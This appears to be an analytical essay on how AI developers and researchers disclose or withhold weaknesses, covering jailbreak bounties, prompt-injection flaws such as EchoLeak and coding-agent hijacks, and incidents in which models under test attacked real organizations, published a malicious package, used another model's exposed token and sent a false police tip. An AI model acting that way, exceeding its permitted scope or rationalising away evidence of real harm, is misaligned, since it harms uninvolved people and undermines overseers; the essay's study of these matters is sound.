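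Only one of the three scenarios in Anthropic's July account involved a shared name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Woodward also pointed out that Irregular gave no dates or other details that would let an outsider check its account. Another developer checking its own tests for the same problem would have learned more from Anthropic than from Irregular.

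#### The models' conduct

Constantin argues that the case is mostly about managing a supplier, because one faulty environment explains what had looked like four separate losses of control. In its July account, Anthropic similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and had apparently believed it.

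In September, Anthropic revised this view. It now thinks its models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and pursued their task recklessly. The main evidence comes from replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered information. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

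In the most reassuring of the three incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but in most of the replays it kept going. Google says that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified real companies. That may be true, but it may also have been luck, and a developer would need to repeat such a run many times to find out.

Both explanations can be right. The models wouldn't have reached any real organization if Irregular had closed the connection, and a more careful model would have stopped sooner when it found the connection open. An open connection in Irregular's environment matters mainly to Irregular's customers, while a tendency to ignore signs that a target is real matters to anyone who gives such a model internet access.

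#### What earlier notice could have changed

All the break-ins with a known date had already happened by the time Anthropic found the incidents, so faster sharing in late July couldn't have prevented them. If Anthropic had caught the January or April runs when they happened and told Irregular, the firm could have closed the connection before Google's tests in May and Meta's in July. Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain, so an early warning might also have spared the domain's owner repeated break-ins. No warning came because monitoring was poor, and nobody yet knew of anything to keep secret.

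A warning about the models' conduct might have helped the UK AI Security Institute. On July 25, it began testing models from OpenAI and another developer, which Martin identifies as Anthropic. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access but hadn't told the models exactly how they could use it. It counted 19 events in which they went beyond the test's limits. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's model had left publicly accessible. Knowing that models under test tend to treat real systems as permitted targets could have led the institute to write clearer rules. But the test began on a Saturday, only a day after Anthropic found its incidents, so it is hard to blame anyone for the lack of a warning.

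By staying silent for seven weeks, Google deprived other developers of evidence about how Gemini had behaved in the faulty environment. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in late August that developers and security firms were reconsidering how they test models. Results from a fourth company would have helped them see whether the problem was specific to certain models. The silence probably did little to expose other developers to the environment itself, which had been public knowledge since July 30.

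The companies also did much of the investigation separately. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts to check for others. Meta reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity. A shared list of test names, dates and attacked addresses might have saved some of this work. Irregular now says it is working with its customers on better ways to share such evidence.

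Sharing quickly can also mislead other developers. Anthropic says its wish to publish fast limited its first analysis, which is partly why the July account was too generous to its models. A rival that read only that account might have checked its test environments but not its models. It would still have been better off than a rival that heard nothing until September.

### The Frontier Model Forum

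All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that these six companies had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their most capable models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers jailbreaks, and presumably also cases where a model attacks real companies during a test.

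The public knows little about how the members use the agreement. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that collect a model's answers in bulk to copy its abilities. This shows that rivals can cooperate against a threat to them all. It is weaker evidence of how readily they would share an embarrassing weakness, because a jailbreak mostly hurts people other than the developers.

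The agreement would have suited the Irregular case, since every developer involved had signed it. OpenAI says that it heard about its own incident from Irregular, and neither its announcement nor Anthropic's July account mentions the Forum. The members may have talked privately. If they relied on Irregular to spread the news, it worked because they happened to share a supplier. If a jailbreak worked on several models, the developers would not have a shared supplier to tell them about it.

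DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI were not among the six companies that signed the agreement, although the CERT Coordination Center had to warn all three about the jailbreaks of 2025. Testing firms, universities and independent researchers are also outside the agreement. Adding members would protect more users, but each addition would increase the risk of a leak, and some American companies would surely object to giving Chinese competitors a working attack. A neutral coordinator can at least warn companies that don't trust each other.

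### Warnings before publication

Researchers and developers have often warned several companies without any formal agreement. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing them in 2023. They expected the companies to block the exact texts in the paper but thought similar ones would keep working.

AI developers have also warned competitors about weaknesses before publishing them. In April 2024, Anthropic confidentially briefed researchers at other AI companies before publishing a jailbreak that exploited models' growing capacity to read long prompts. Anthropic said that one defense had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in a test, so the warning came with some idea of how to respond. Two months later, Microsoft described a jailbreak that had worked on models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and said it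 had told other developers beforehand. Neither company appears to have suffered for warning its rivals. But in both cases the finder chose whom to warn, and any company it overlooked would have learned of the jailbreak at the same time as attackers. Contract terms can also stop a finder who has reported a weakness to one developer from warning another.

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the 2026 benchmark, consulted companies and other interested parties before it released its results. It published the success rates but withheld the prompts, which it keeps for approved auditors and trusted researchers. A developer outside that group can learn from the report that known jailbreaks still work on some models, but it needs the prompts to test its own models for the same jailbreaks.

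## What does secrecy do to users and to businesses that build on a model?

Users and deployers can usually protect themselves without the prompts that a developer needs for testing, but they need to know which product has the weakness, what could happen, and what to switch off until it is fixed. Otherwise they keep taking a risk they never agreed to and have no reason to check whether anything has already gone wrong. How much harm secrecy does depends largely on whether the developer can fix the problem for everyone at once.

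### What users can do with a warning

Switching off the faulty feature is the simplest precaution, but often the most disruptive. For AI agents, limiting what they can reach may be enough. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* recommends giving coding agents "least privilege", meaning only the access a task requires, running them in isolation and monitoring them continuously. An agent that reviews code, for example, doesn't need the password for publishing the finished program. Without that password, an attacker who takes control of the agent through hostile text can't use it to publish anything.

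| Step | What the user has to know | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature | Which product and feature have the weakness | The work the feature did |
| Limit an agent's access | What an attacker could reach through it | The attacker can still misuse whatever access remains |
| Install an update | Which versions are safe | There has to be a fix |
| Double-check answers | Which kinds of answer are unreliable | Checking takes time |
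| Look for past harm | When the weakness began and what traces it leaves | Old records may be gone |
| Choose another product | How the vendor handled the problem | The new product may share the weakness |

Users could take most of these steps without any warning, but each has a downside. Suppose that disconnecting an email assistant costs a business $200 a day in lost work, and that a theft of its mail would cost $500,000. Disconnecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a theft is above 1 in 2,500 per day. A business that hasn't been warned will probably assume a much lower risk and leave the assistant connected. If it then learns that a single email could expose its mailbox, it might reasonably disconnect the assistant for a few weeks.

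Checking for past harm is still useful after a developer repairs a flaw. The repair can stop an attacker from stealing more access keys, but keys already stolen keep working until their owner replaces them. If the developer tells nobody about the flaw, the owner has no reason to replace them.

Moving to another product takes longer, and businesses that use only one supplier may have no alternative ready, as some presumably found when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026. Secrecy also makes it harder to choose well between vendors. If one vendor publishes its weaknesses and another hides its own, a customer who counts advisories will think the first is less safe.

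### EchoLeak

Secrecy harms users least when the developer runs the service and can fix it for everyone. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's email and documents. An outsider could extract sensitive company data by sending an email, without the victim clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the patch in May and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, under the name EchoLeak.

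The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and Aim waited to publish until those were fixed too. Aim had good reason to wait, because publishing in April would have drawn attackers to a product that was still vulnerable.

Microsoft said it had already updated its products against EchoLeak, that no customers were affected and that customers didn't need to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* adds that Microsoft's disclosure, which carried a CVE number, reported no attacks. If that is right, customers lost very little by learning of the flaw only in June. But they had to rely on Microsoft to search for past attacks, because they had no reason to keep evidence of attacks through a flaw they didn't know about.

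In the four or five months before the fix, employees couldn't have prevented the attack by avoiding suspicious links. An administrator could have kept the most sensitive files out of Copilot's reach, and advice to do so needn't have revealed much about the weakness. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. His general rule was that a system becomes risky when it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send data out.

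Attackers would have learned almost nothing new from a reminder of that rule in February 2025. Some customers might have acted on it, although a general reminder is easy to ignore, and a specific one from Microsoft would have drawn attackers' attention to Copilot. On balance, Aim's silence about the technique seems right, but Microsoft could probably have done more to help cautious customers limit Copilot's access in the meantime.

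### ChromaDB

Many businesses that build on a language model also use a vector database, which stores documents so that software can find passages by meaning. ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, has about 13 million downloads a month. In 2026 the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a software vulnerability that let anyone who could reach an affected ChromaDB server over the network take it over without a password. The attacker could then read the stored data and any access keys the server held.

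Nobody had agreed to keep the weakness secret for long. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) lists HiddenLayer's attempts to reach Chroma, the company behind the database. HiddenLayer wrote to the address on Chroma's security page on February 17, tried other company addresses on February 24, and went through IT-ISAC, a group through which technology companies share security information, on March 5. It tried all of these channels, and social media, one last time on April 16. HiddenLayer published on May 18, 90 days after its first message.

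SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reports that an independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, claimed to have already reported the flaw in November 2025 and also received no answer. SecurityWeek asked Chroma for a statement too and had received none when it published. If Azraelxuemo is right, two parties found the same flaw within about three months, and an attacker might well have found it in that time too.

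HiddenLayer's article described two ways for users to protect themselves without a patch. They could run the Rust version of the server, which doesn't have the flaw, or allow only trusted computers to connect to the Python version. Users could have done either in November 2025, about six months earlier, if someone had told them.

Withholding the advice made sense while Chroma might still reply, but by early March a reply looked unlikely. The Zero Day Initiative's rule for vendors it can't reach would have allowed publication on March 10, almost ten weeks before HiddenLayer published. Chroma showed no sign of using the extra time to write a fix.

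However, publishing the whole method in March would have helped attackers while users had no patch. HiddenLayer faced the same problem in May, when it published the method together with advice to restrict connections. It could have published the advice in March and the method later. The early advice would have prompted some attackers to look for the flaw, but users who followed it would have been protected from outsiders even if the attackers found the flaw.

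It's unclear how many users were at risk. Of the ChromaDB servers HiddenLayer found on the open internet, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions that include the flaw. SecurityWeek treated all of these as vulnerable, but some may have been running the safe Rust server, so 73% is better read as an upper limit. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683* says that attackers are exploiting the flaw. HiddenLayer mentions no attacks in its article, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether any have occurred.

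Publication didn't bring a quick fix either. On June 12, HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) disclosed another serious flaw, this one exploitable only after logging in, in versions up to the latest Python release. An entry dated June 29 in OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, a public catalog of flaws in open-source software, listed no fix for the original vulnerability.

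But publication let deployers check their own products. After a related ChromaDB flaw became public, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* reported that the company's AI products contained a vulnerable version of the database but didn't run the affected server as their default interface. Customers could see from this that the default setup was much safer than the version number suggested. Red Hat could determine this only because it knew which part of ChromaDB had the flaw.

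### Unannounced fixes in coding agents

A fix can also exist for months without reaching the people who need it. BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the following timeline for the three AI agents that Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins University hijacked through GitHub.

| Agent | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | October 17, 2025 | Fix and bounty on November 25, 2025 |
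| Google's Gemini CLI Action | October 29, 2025 | Bounty on January 20, 2026 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | February 8, 2026 | Fix and bounty on March 4, 2026 |

BestHub reports that Google paid $1,337, although The Next Web says the amount is undisclosed. The intervals are quite short, at 39 days for Anthropic and 24 for GitHub, so it would be unfair to say the vendors ignored these reports. But none of them then published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so users learned the news in 2026 from Guan and the press.

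In an interview with The Register, reposted by ThreatCluster, Guan said some users were certainly "pinned to a vulnerable version". Pinning means telling a system to keep using one version of a program until someone deliberately changes it. Businesses do this because an automatic update might break something they have tested, but they then rely on advisories to learn when the old version has become dangerous.

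Large companies rarely read all those advisories by hand. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, explains that a new CVE number triggers updates to security scanners and alerts to engineers whose systems contain the flawed version. Without a number, the scanner finds nothing wrong. A company with a well-run security team could therefore get a clean report on an agent that an outsider could take over.

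Customers needed to know which versions blocked the reported attack and whether to replace their keys. Telling them would have revealed little to attackers, who can read the same public repository. A vendor might point to that repository in its defense, as Anthropic did over another fix to Claude Code. It might also argue that every agent that reads strangers' text is open to prompt injection, so an advisory about one example could give the false impression that the rest of the problem has gone away. The vendor can address that concern by wording the advisory carefully.

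By August 2026 at least one of these companies was doing more. Researchers at Black Hat, a security conference, presented new flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit through a single GitHub issue (a public bug report or request). eSecurity Planet reports that all three vendors released mitigations, and that Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE number. It warns that organizations with similar default settings may still be at risk, so even users who install every update may have to restrict what their agents can do.

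### Models that get worse without notice

An unannounced change can hurt a business even when no attacker is involved. In the summer of 2025, some Anthropic customers got worse answers than usual. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's explanation, which had appeared by September 9. One bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between August 5 and September 4, and its effect grew from August 29. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic had earlier reported bugs that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

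The notice also responded to accusations against the company, so people had been complaining before they had an explanation. This doesn't show that Anthropic hid the bugs. It may have had as much trouble finding them as its customers did, because language models make occasional mistakes even when they are working properly.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is for a customer to notice that a model has got worse. Suppose a business knows that its assistant normally gets 2% of answers wrong, and a bug raises this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the business would have to check about 1,400 answers. Staff checking 50 a day would need four weeks, nearly as long as the main Sonnet 4 bug lasted. If the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, it would give about 2,800 extra wrong ones in that time.

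The developer sees far more traffic and could in principle detect the same change within hours, although it usually doesn't know which answers are wrong. Once it suspects a problem, it can send customers a notice with a start date so they can recheck the work done since then. It can add that the cause is still unknown. Attackers gain little from learning that a model has been making more mistakes, so the security argument for waiting hardly applies. The remaining reasons to wait are mostly to avoid a false alarm and to avoid embarrassment.

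Testing a model once and staying on the same version doesn't protect a business that builds on it, because a fault in the systems that run the model can change its answers while its name stays the same. The business's test results then no longer describe the product its customers use, and nothing prompts the business to test again.

Some unannounced changes are deliberate. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard that limited help with developing frontier language models, and users couldn't see when it was active. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic first defended the restriction, then decided to make it visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic may have worried that a visible safeguard would be easier to get around. But a researcher who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether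 Fable 5 lacked the ability or the safeguard had limited the answer, and any measurement of the model's skill at that work would have been too low.

Fortune also describes a wave of complaints earlier in 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code in ways that developers said made it worse. Unannounced improvements can cause trouble too. A stricter classifier that blocks a jailbreak might also stop a hospital's software from summarizing toxicology reports. Unaware of the change, the hospital's engineers would start by looking for a mistake in their own code.

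Silent fixes also make security tests harder to interpret. Suppose a deployer finds a prompt injection in March that no longer works in April. The developer may have removed the weakness, or it may have blocked only that wording, as Nasr and colleagues believed OpenAI had done with their attack on ChatGPT. The deployer has to decide whether to reconnect the model to its customer records without knowing which of these happened. If the developer published a short, dated note about the change to its filter, the deployer would at least know to try variations of the injection first.

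### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Some people affected by a model's failures never chose to use it. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a form to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the place named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

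Anthropic told the police it had discovered the tip on September 28. It notified them on October 7 and published an account on October 9. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam, and said it had never reached homicide investigators. They called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, reports that police officials met with Anthropic's representatives.

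The complaint combines two delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. Faster disclosure could have shortened only the nine days. Anthropic would have had to watch its model more closely while the model was acting on real websites, or search the records sooner, to shorten the 72.

Incidents are hard to find by searching the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for more cases like the break-ins during Irregular's tests. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. On September 9 Anthropic reported that it had found no further cases of similar or worse severity. It found the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. The model had sent the tip through a form on a public website, which leaves much less obvious traces than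 a break-in. Preventing the submission would have been easier than finding it later, for instance by forbidding the model to send forms or by having it practice on copies of websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases it describes, some of which involved other government websites, had "minimal real-world impact". That appears to be true of the Philadelphia case. But the police haven't explained why the website marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic couldn't have counted on that happening. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, while the only people who could have told them hadn't yet noticed what the model had done.

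The nine days are harder to judge. Anthropic may have needed some of them to confirm what had happened and find the right person to tell. It was also dealing with several agencies, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it briefed the White House. Still, the police needed only the date and the text of the form to find the tip and make sure nobody acted on it. Anthropic could have sent those on September 28 and the explanation later, without giving attackers anything useful.

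Anthropic had a better reason to withhold details from its public account. It left out the organizations' names and some details of each case, partly because the organizations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In some cases Claude had exploited a basic software flaw or gotten past a restriction on data, and a full description could have shown others how to do the same. The organizations needed the details to repair their websites, and Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved.

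## What does secrecy do to independent researchers?

Anthropic found the false tip to Philadelphia police in its own records. An outsider who finds a weakness has to report it to someone who can act on it, and many AI companies provide no address for that. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li studied how 264 AI vendors receive reports. They took the vendors from nine of the market research firm Gartner's product lists and searched the vendors' websites, bug bounty platforms and the standard file in which websites list security contacts. They found a policy or at least a contact address for 168 vendors, but no channel for the other 96, or 36% of the sample. A few of those may have had a well-hidden one, but a researcher with something to report would probably have missed it too.

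Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Companies that supply models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI and just 8% lacking a reporting channel. A vendor that doesn't mention AI may still accept a report about it, but the researcher can't tell in advance. Cursor, for instance, didn't mention AI in its policy but has patched prompt injections in its coding assistant.

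Eleven vendors' policies mentioned jailbreaks, and 3 of those vendors accepted reports of them. Seven mentioned hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and 1 accepted reports. Vendors accepted reports much more often for prompt injection (10 of 14) and model extraction, in which someone copies a model by studying its answers (9 of 10). Piao and colleagues suspect that vendors were more willing to accept extraction reports because their own property is at risk. These counts are small and cover only policies that mention each problem, so the proportions don't apply to AI companies in general. Only about 1% of the 264 vendors explicitly accepted jailbreak reports.

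Policies also came later than the research and the incidents. The earliest mention of AI that the team found dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty program. Public reports of AI incidents go back to at least 2012, and academics were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The lag was about a year for prompt injection, because the software company Asana agreed to consider such reports in 2020. These comparisons are rough because a vendor may have accepted AI reports for years under its general rules.

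The team also found that 41% of 320 recorded incidents involving vendors in the sample concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident records rely heavily on news coverage, which probably favors misinformation over unnoticed technical attacks, so the true gap may be smaller.

### The terms of a jailbreak bounty

According to an August 2026 review by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies use private programs to pay for universal jailbreaks that make a model help with biological weapons.

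Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Under the terms as they stood in May 2026, a researcher applies, signs a non-disclosure agreement and then gets free access to a copy of the newest model with its current classifiers, along with a set of harmful questions the jailbreak has to make the model answer. Participants may reveal that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal almost anything else, including the questions, details of the classifiers and any jailbreak, even one that no longer works. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

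OpenAI's program has become easier to enter. In 2025 the company took applications for its GPT-5 biology bounty for three weeks. On July 9, 2026, it turned the latest version into a permanent private program with rolling applications and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants still have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The July announcement doesn't include the agreement's text, but the terms of the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

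Anthropic treats people who find ordinary software vulnerabilities quite differently, as the last column shows.

| | Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Anthropic, software vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Almost anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Required | None mentioned |
| Publishing after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent | No right to publish mentioned | Yes, once Anthropic confirms the timing |
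| Telling another developer | Apparently only with consent | Unclear | Free to report similar flaws |

The last row matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's. In its responsible disclosure policy for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic encourages researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each one, and promises never to restrict them from doing so. The terms of its jailbreak program contain no such promise. Read literally, they would require a participant whose jailbreak also works on a Google model to get Anthropic's permission before warning Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, and Anthropic might well give permission if asked. But a researcher without a lawyer will probably avoid the legal risk by telling nobody.

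An agreement with no end date is also hard on researchers whose careers depend on publishing. A doctoral student who spends three months on a jailbreak and then submits it may never be able to put it in a thesis, whether or not the company pays. The rewards are not trivial. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns a base reward of up to $30,000, less than a universal jailbreak does. Only exceptional finds can earn the full $172,000. For many researchers, a higher reward only partly makes up for having to stay silent.

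Participants also can't check how the company grades their work. Anthropic uses an internal rubric that measures how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are, and decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak qualifies. A developer has some reason to grade harshly, since every success costs it money and makes its safeguards look worse, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. If a company rejects a submission, the agreement still prevents the researcher from asking other experts whether the decision was fair.

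Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome a draft scale that Anthropic has published for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could get hold of it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last point. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that the same jailbreak can get a lower rating if its finder reports it privately than if they post it online.

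### Reporting without an agreement

Researchers who aren't accepted into a private program, or don't want to sign its agreement, have to find another way to report weaknesses. OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It pays for prompt injections that work at least half the time, but leaves jailbreaks to the private programs. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty and asks people to report them by email.

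Barton-Cooper sent a report to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at an email address of this kind and received no reply. The company's bounty rules direct reports about its models to that address.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment. Google has a separate form for legally objectionable content, where it warns that a report doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools are designed for reporting a single bad answer and have no place to explain a method that produces hundreds.

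Connections inside AI companies help researchers get heard, but don't guarantee that developers will fix what they report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which knows people at several leading developers because it tests their models before release. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, choose their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act. In the pair's experience, a report often reaches the right team only if the sender already knows somebody on it.

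They argue for reform in their essay and want a neutral clearinghouse to take reports for every developer. Both do this work themselves, so they have an interest in better terms. Anyone can check the bounty rules they criticize, but their account of private dealings with companies rests on their word. They overstate the problem when they write that an outsider has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak related to biological or similar weapons. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for reporting universal jailbreaks on biological threats. The page didn't mention a non-disclosure agreement or say whether researchers would get a reply, a reward or permission to publish. Anthropic has since opened a program for cybersecurity jailbreaks that doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement.

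Strict terms can also discourage researchers from reporting weaknesses to developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead, where attackers see them on the same day as the developer. Some who might have joined a program may stop looking. One person wrote on Hacker News that the biology bounty was within their field but that signing the agreement was "a lot to ask". One forum comment is weak evidence, but developers could settle the matter by publishing figures they already have, such as how many people apply, how many refuse to sign and how many submissions they reject. These figures would not reveal anything about an attack.

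### The developers' reasons

Google has explained most clearly why it doesn't pay for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company rewards attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, but not jailbreaks, prompt injections on their own, or other problems with what a model says. Google thinks a bounty program is the wrong format for those problems because such programs exist to reward people quickly for security flaws. It prefers reports made inside the product, which can include the model and the conversation's context. It also argues that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

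Hallucination and bias fit that description well. Google would probably learn more about bias from a thousand thumbs-down reports than from one researcher's write-up, and no engineer can resolve a bug report as broad as "sometimes wrong about history". A universal jailbreak fits less well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples, and the experiment by Peng and colleagues supports their claim.

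Piao and colleagues found that Google gives another reason in its rules, which is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a good reason to ignore someone who gets a chatbot to swear. But a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon can harm people outside the session, so a rule that ranks weaknesses by whose account they affect will put some of the most dangerous ones last.

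Other vendors in the study gave more practical explanations. Eight said certain reports showed no measurable harm, and five said the behavior couldn't be reproduced reliably. OpenAI said problems with a model are not separate flaws it can fix directly. Some filtering is necessary, because almost anyone can get a model to say something embarrassing and send in a screenshot. OpenAI's public program excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that a search engine would find. A developer could apply that filter and still accept the serious cases.

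Critics sometimes underrate the reasons for the non-disclosure agreements, but those reasons don't explain why a participant can't say, a year after the fix, that a jailbreak existed and roughly how serious it was. In an earlier Anthropic bounty, participants tested unreleased safeguards, and a leak would have given attackers a head start. The current program mostly tests safeguards already in use, although it occasionally includes unreleased ones. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, since they show what the company considers dangerous, and a participant who had seen them could prepare answers.

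### What other researchers lose

Secrecy makes researchers repeat each other's work. Anthropic's public bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and an earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* ruled out payment for anything the company already knew about. Both rules are reasonable, but researchers who can't see what others have reported have no way to avoid duplicates.

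Secrecy leads to more duplicated work as safeguards improve, because there are fewer jailbreaks left to find. Suppose ten researchers each find one jailbreak, and each is equally likely to find any of the 20 that exist. On average they'll find about eight different ones, so about two of the ten will have repeated someone else's work. If only five jailbreaks exist, they'll find four or five different ones on average, and more than half of the work will be duplication.

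Duplicate reports have some value to the developer because they show how easily other people find the same weakness. Nobody has published this rediscovery rate for AI models, but developers with bounty programs could probably calculate it from their own files. Developers can also prevent some of the wasted work without revealing a technique. In May 2026 Anthropic told researchers that it was working on a broad fix for a group of flaws in Claude Code's permission prompts. It said it would probably close new reports about them as duplicates, so anyone who read the notice could work on something else.

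Secrecy also makes replication harder, and sometimes the researchers themselves impose it. In Owiredu-Ashley (2026), *ADVERSA*, an independent researcher used one AI model to attack three others in conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, two of five against Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The researcher tried each harmful goal only once on each model, so the difference between the models could easily be chance. The obvious next step is to run the same attacks many more times.

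Nobody else can repeat the test, because Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and two of the five goals under a disclosure policy. The release includes the code, the scores and the judging models' reasons for them, so others can check the arithmetic and generate similar attacks. But if their results differed, they couldn't tell whether the cause was chance, different prompts or an unannounced fix. Withholding the goals probably protected little, since they came from public benchmarks. The choice is harder for the prompts, but sharing them with a few trusted people, as MLCommons does, would have let somebody repeat the test.

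Outsiders who design a new defense can test it only against attacks they know about. A filter might stop 95% of published jailbreaks but only half of those in a developer's private files, and the people who built it wouldn't know. The jailbreaks that beat current safeguards would make the best test, but participants in the bounty programs can't share them. The large developers can test their own defenses against both published and private jailbreaks, but universities and small companies that buy a filter from someone else can't, so they are likely to overestimate their defenses.

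Confidential results can also make an accurate safety claim misleading. Suppose a developer writes that outside experts tested its model for six months and that it knows of no working universal jailbreak. That could be true even if the experts found 12 and the developer blocked each one. Most readers would want to know about the 12, because they make a thirteenth seem likely. The experts couldn't disclose them without breaking their confidentiality agreements.

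It's hard to say how often this happens, because the agreements keep the evidence secret. Developers publish some of their failures. Anthropic, for instance, described the universal jailbreak that government testers had found in its classifiers and the one in Amazon's report, but it chose when to do so and how much to say. Even a public dispute may not help outsiders much. In the June 2026 argument over whether a researcher had jailbroken Fable 5, neither side fully disclosed the technical details, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, so readers had to decide whom to trust.

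### Lawsuits, bans and safe harbor

To show that a jailbreak works, a researcher usually has to ask a model for something harmful, which the developer's usage rules forbid. The developer could then close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. The effect of an implied threat is hard to measure because research that never happened can't be counted. But a ban would be serious for someone whose project compares several companies' models, or who uses the same account for everyday work.

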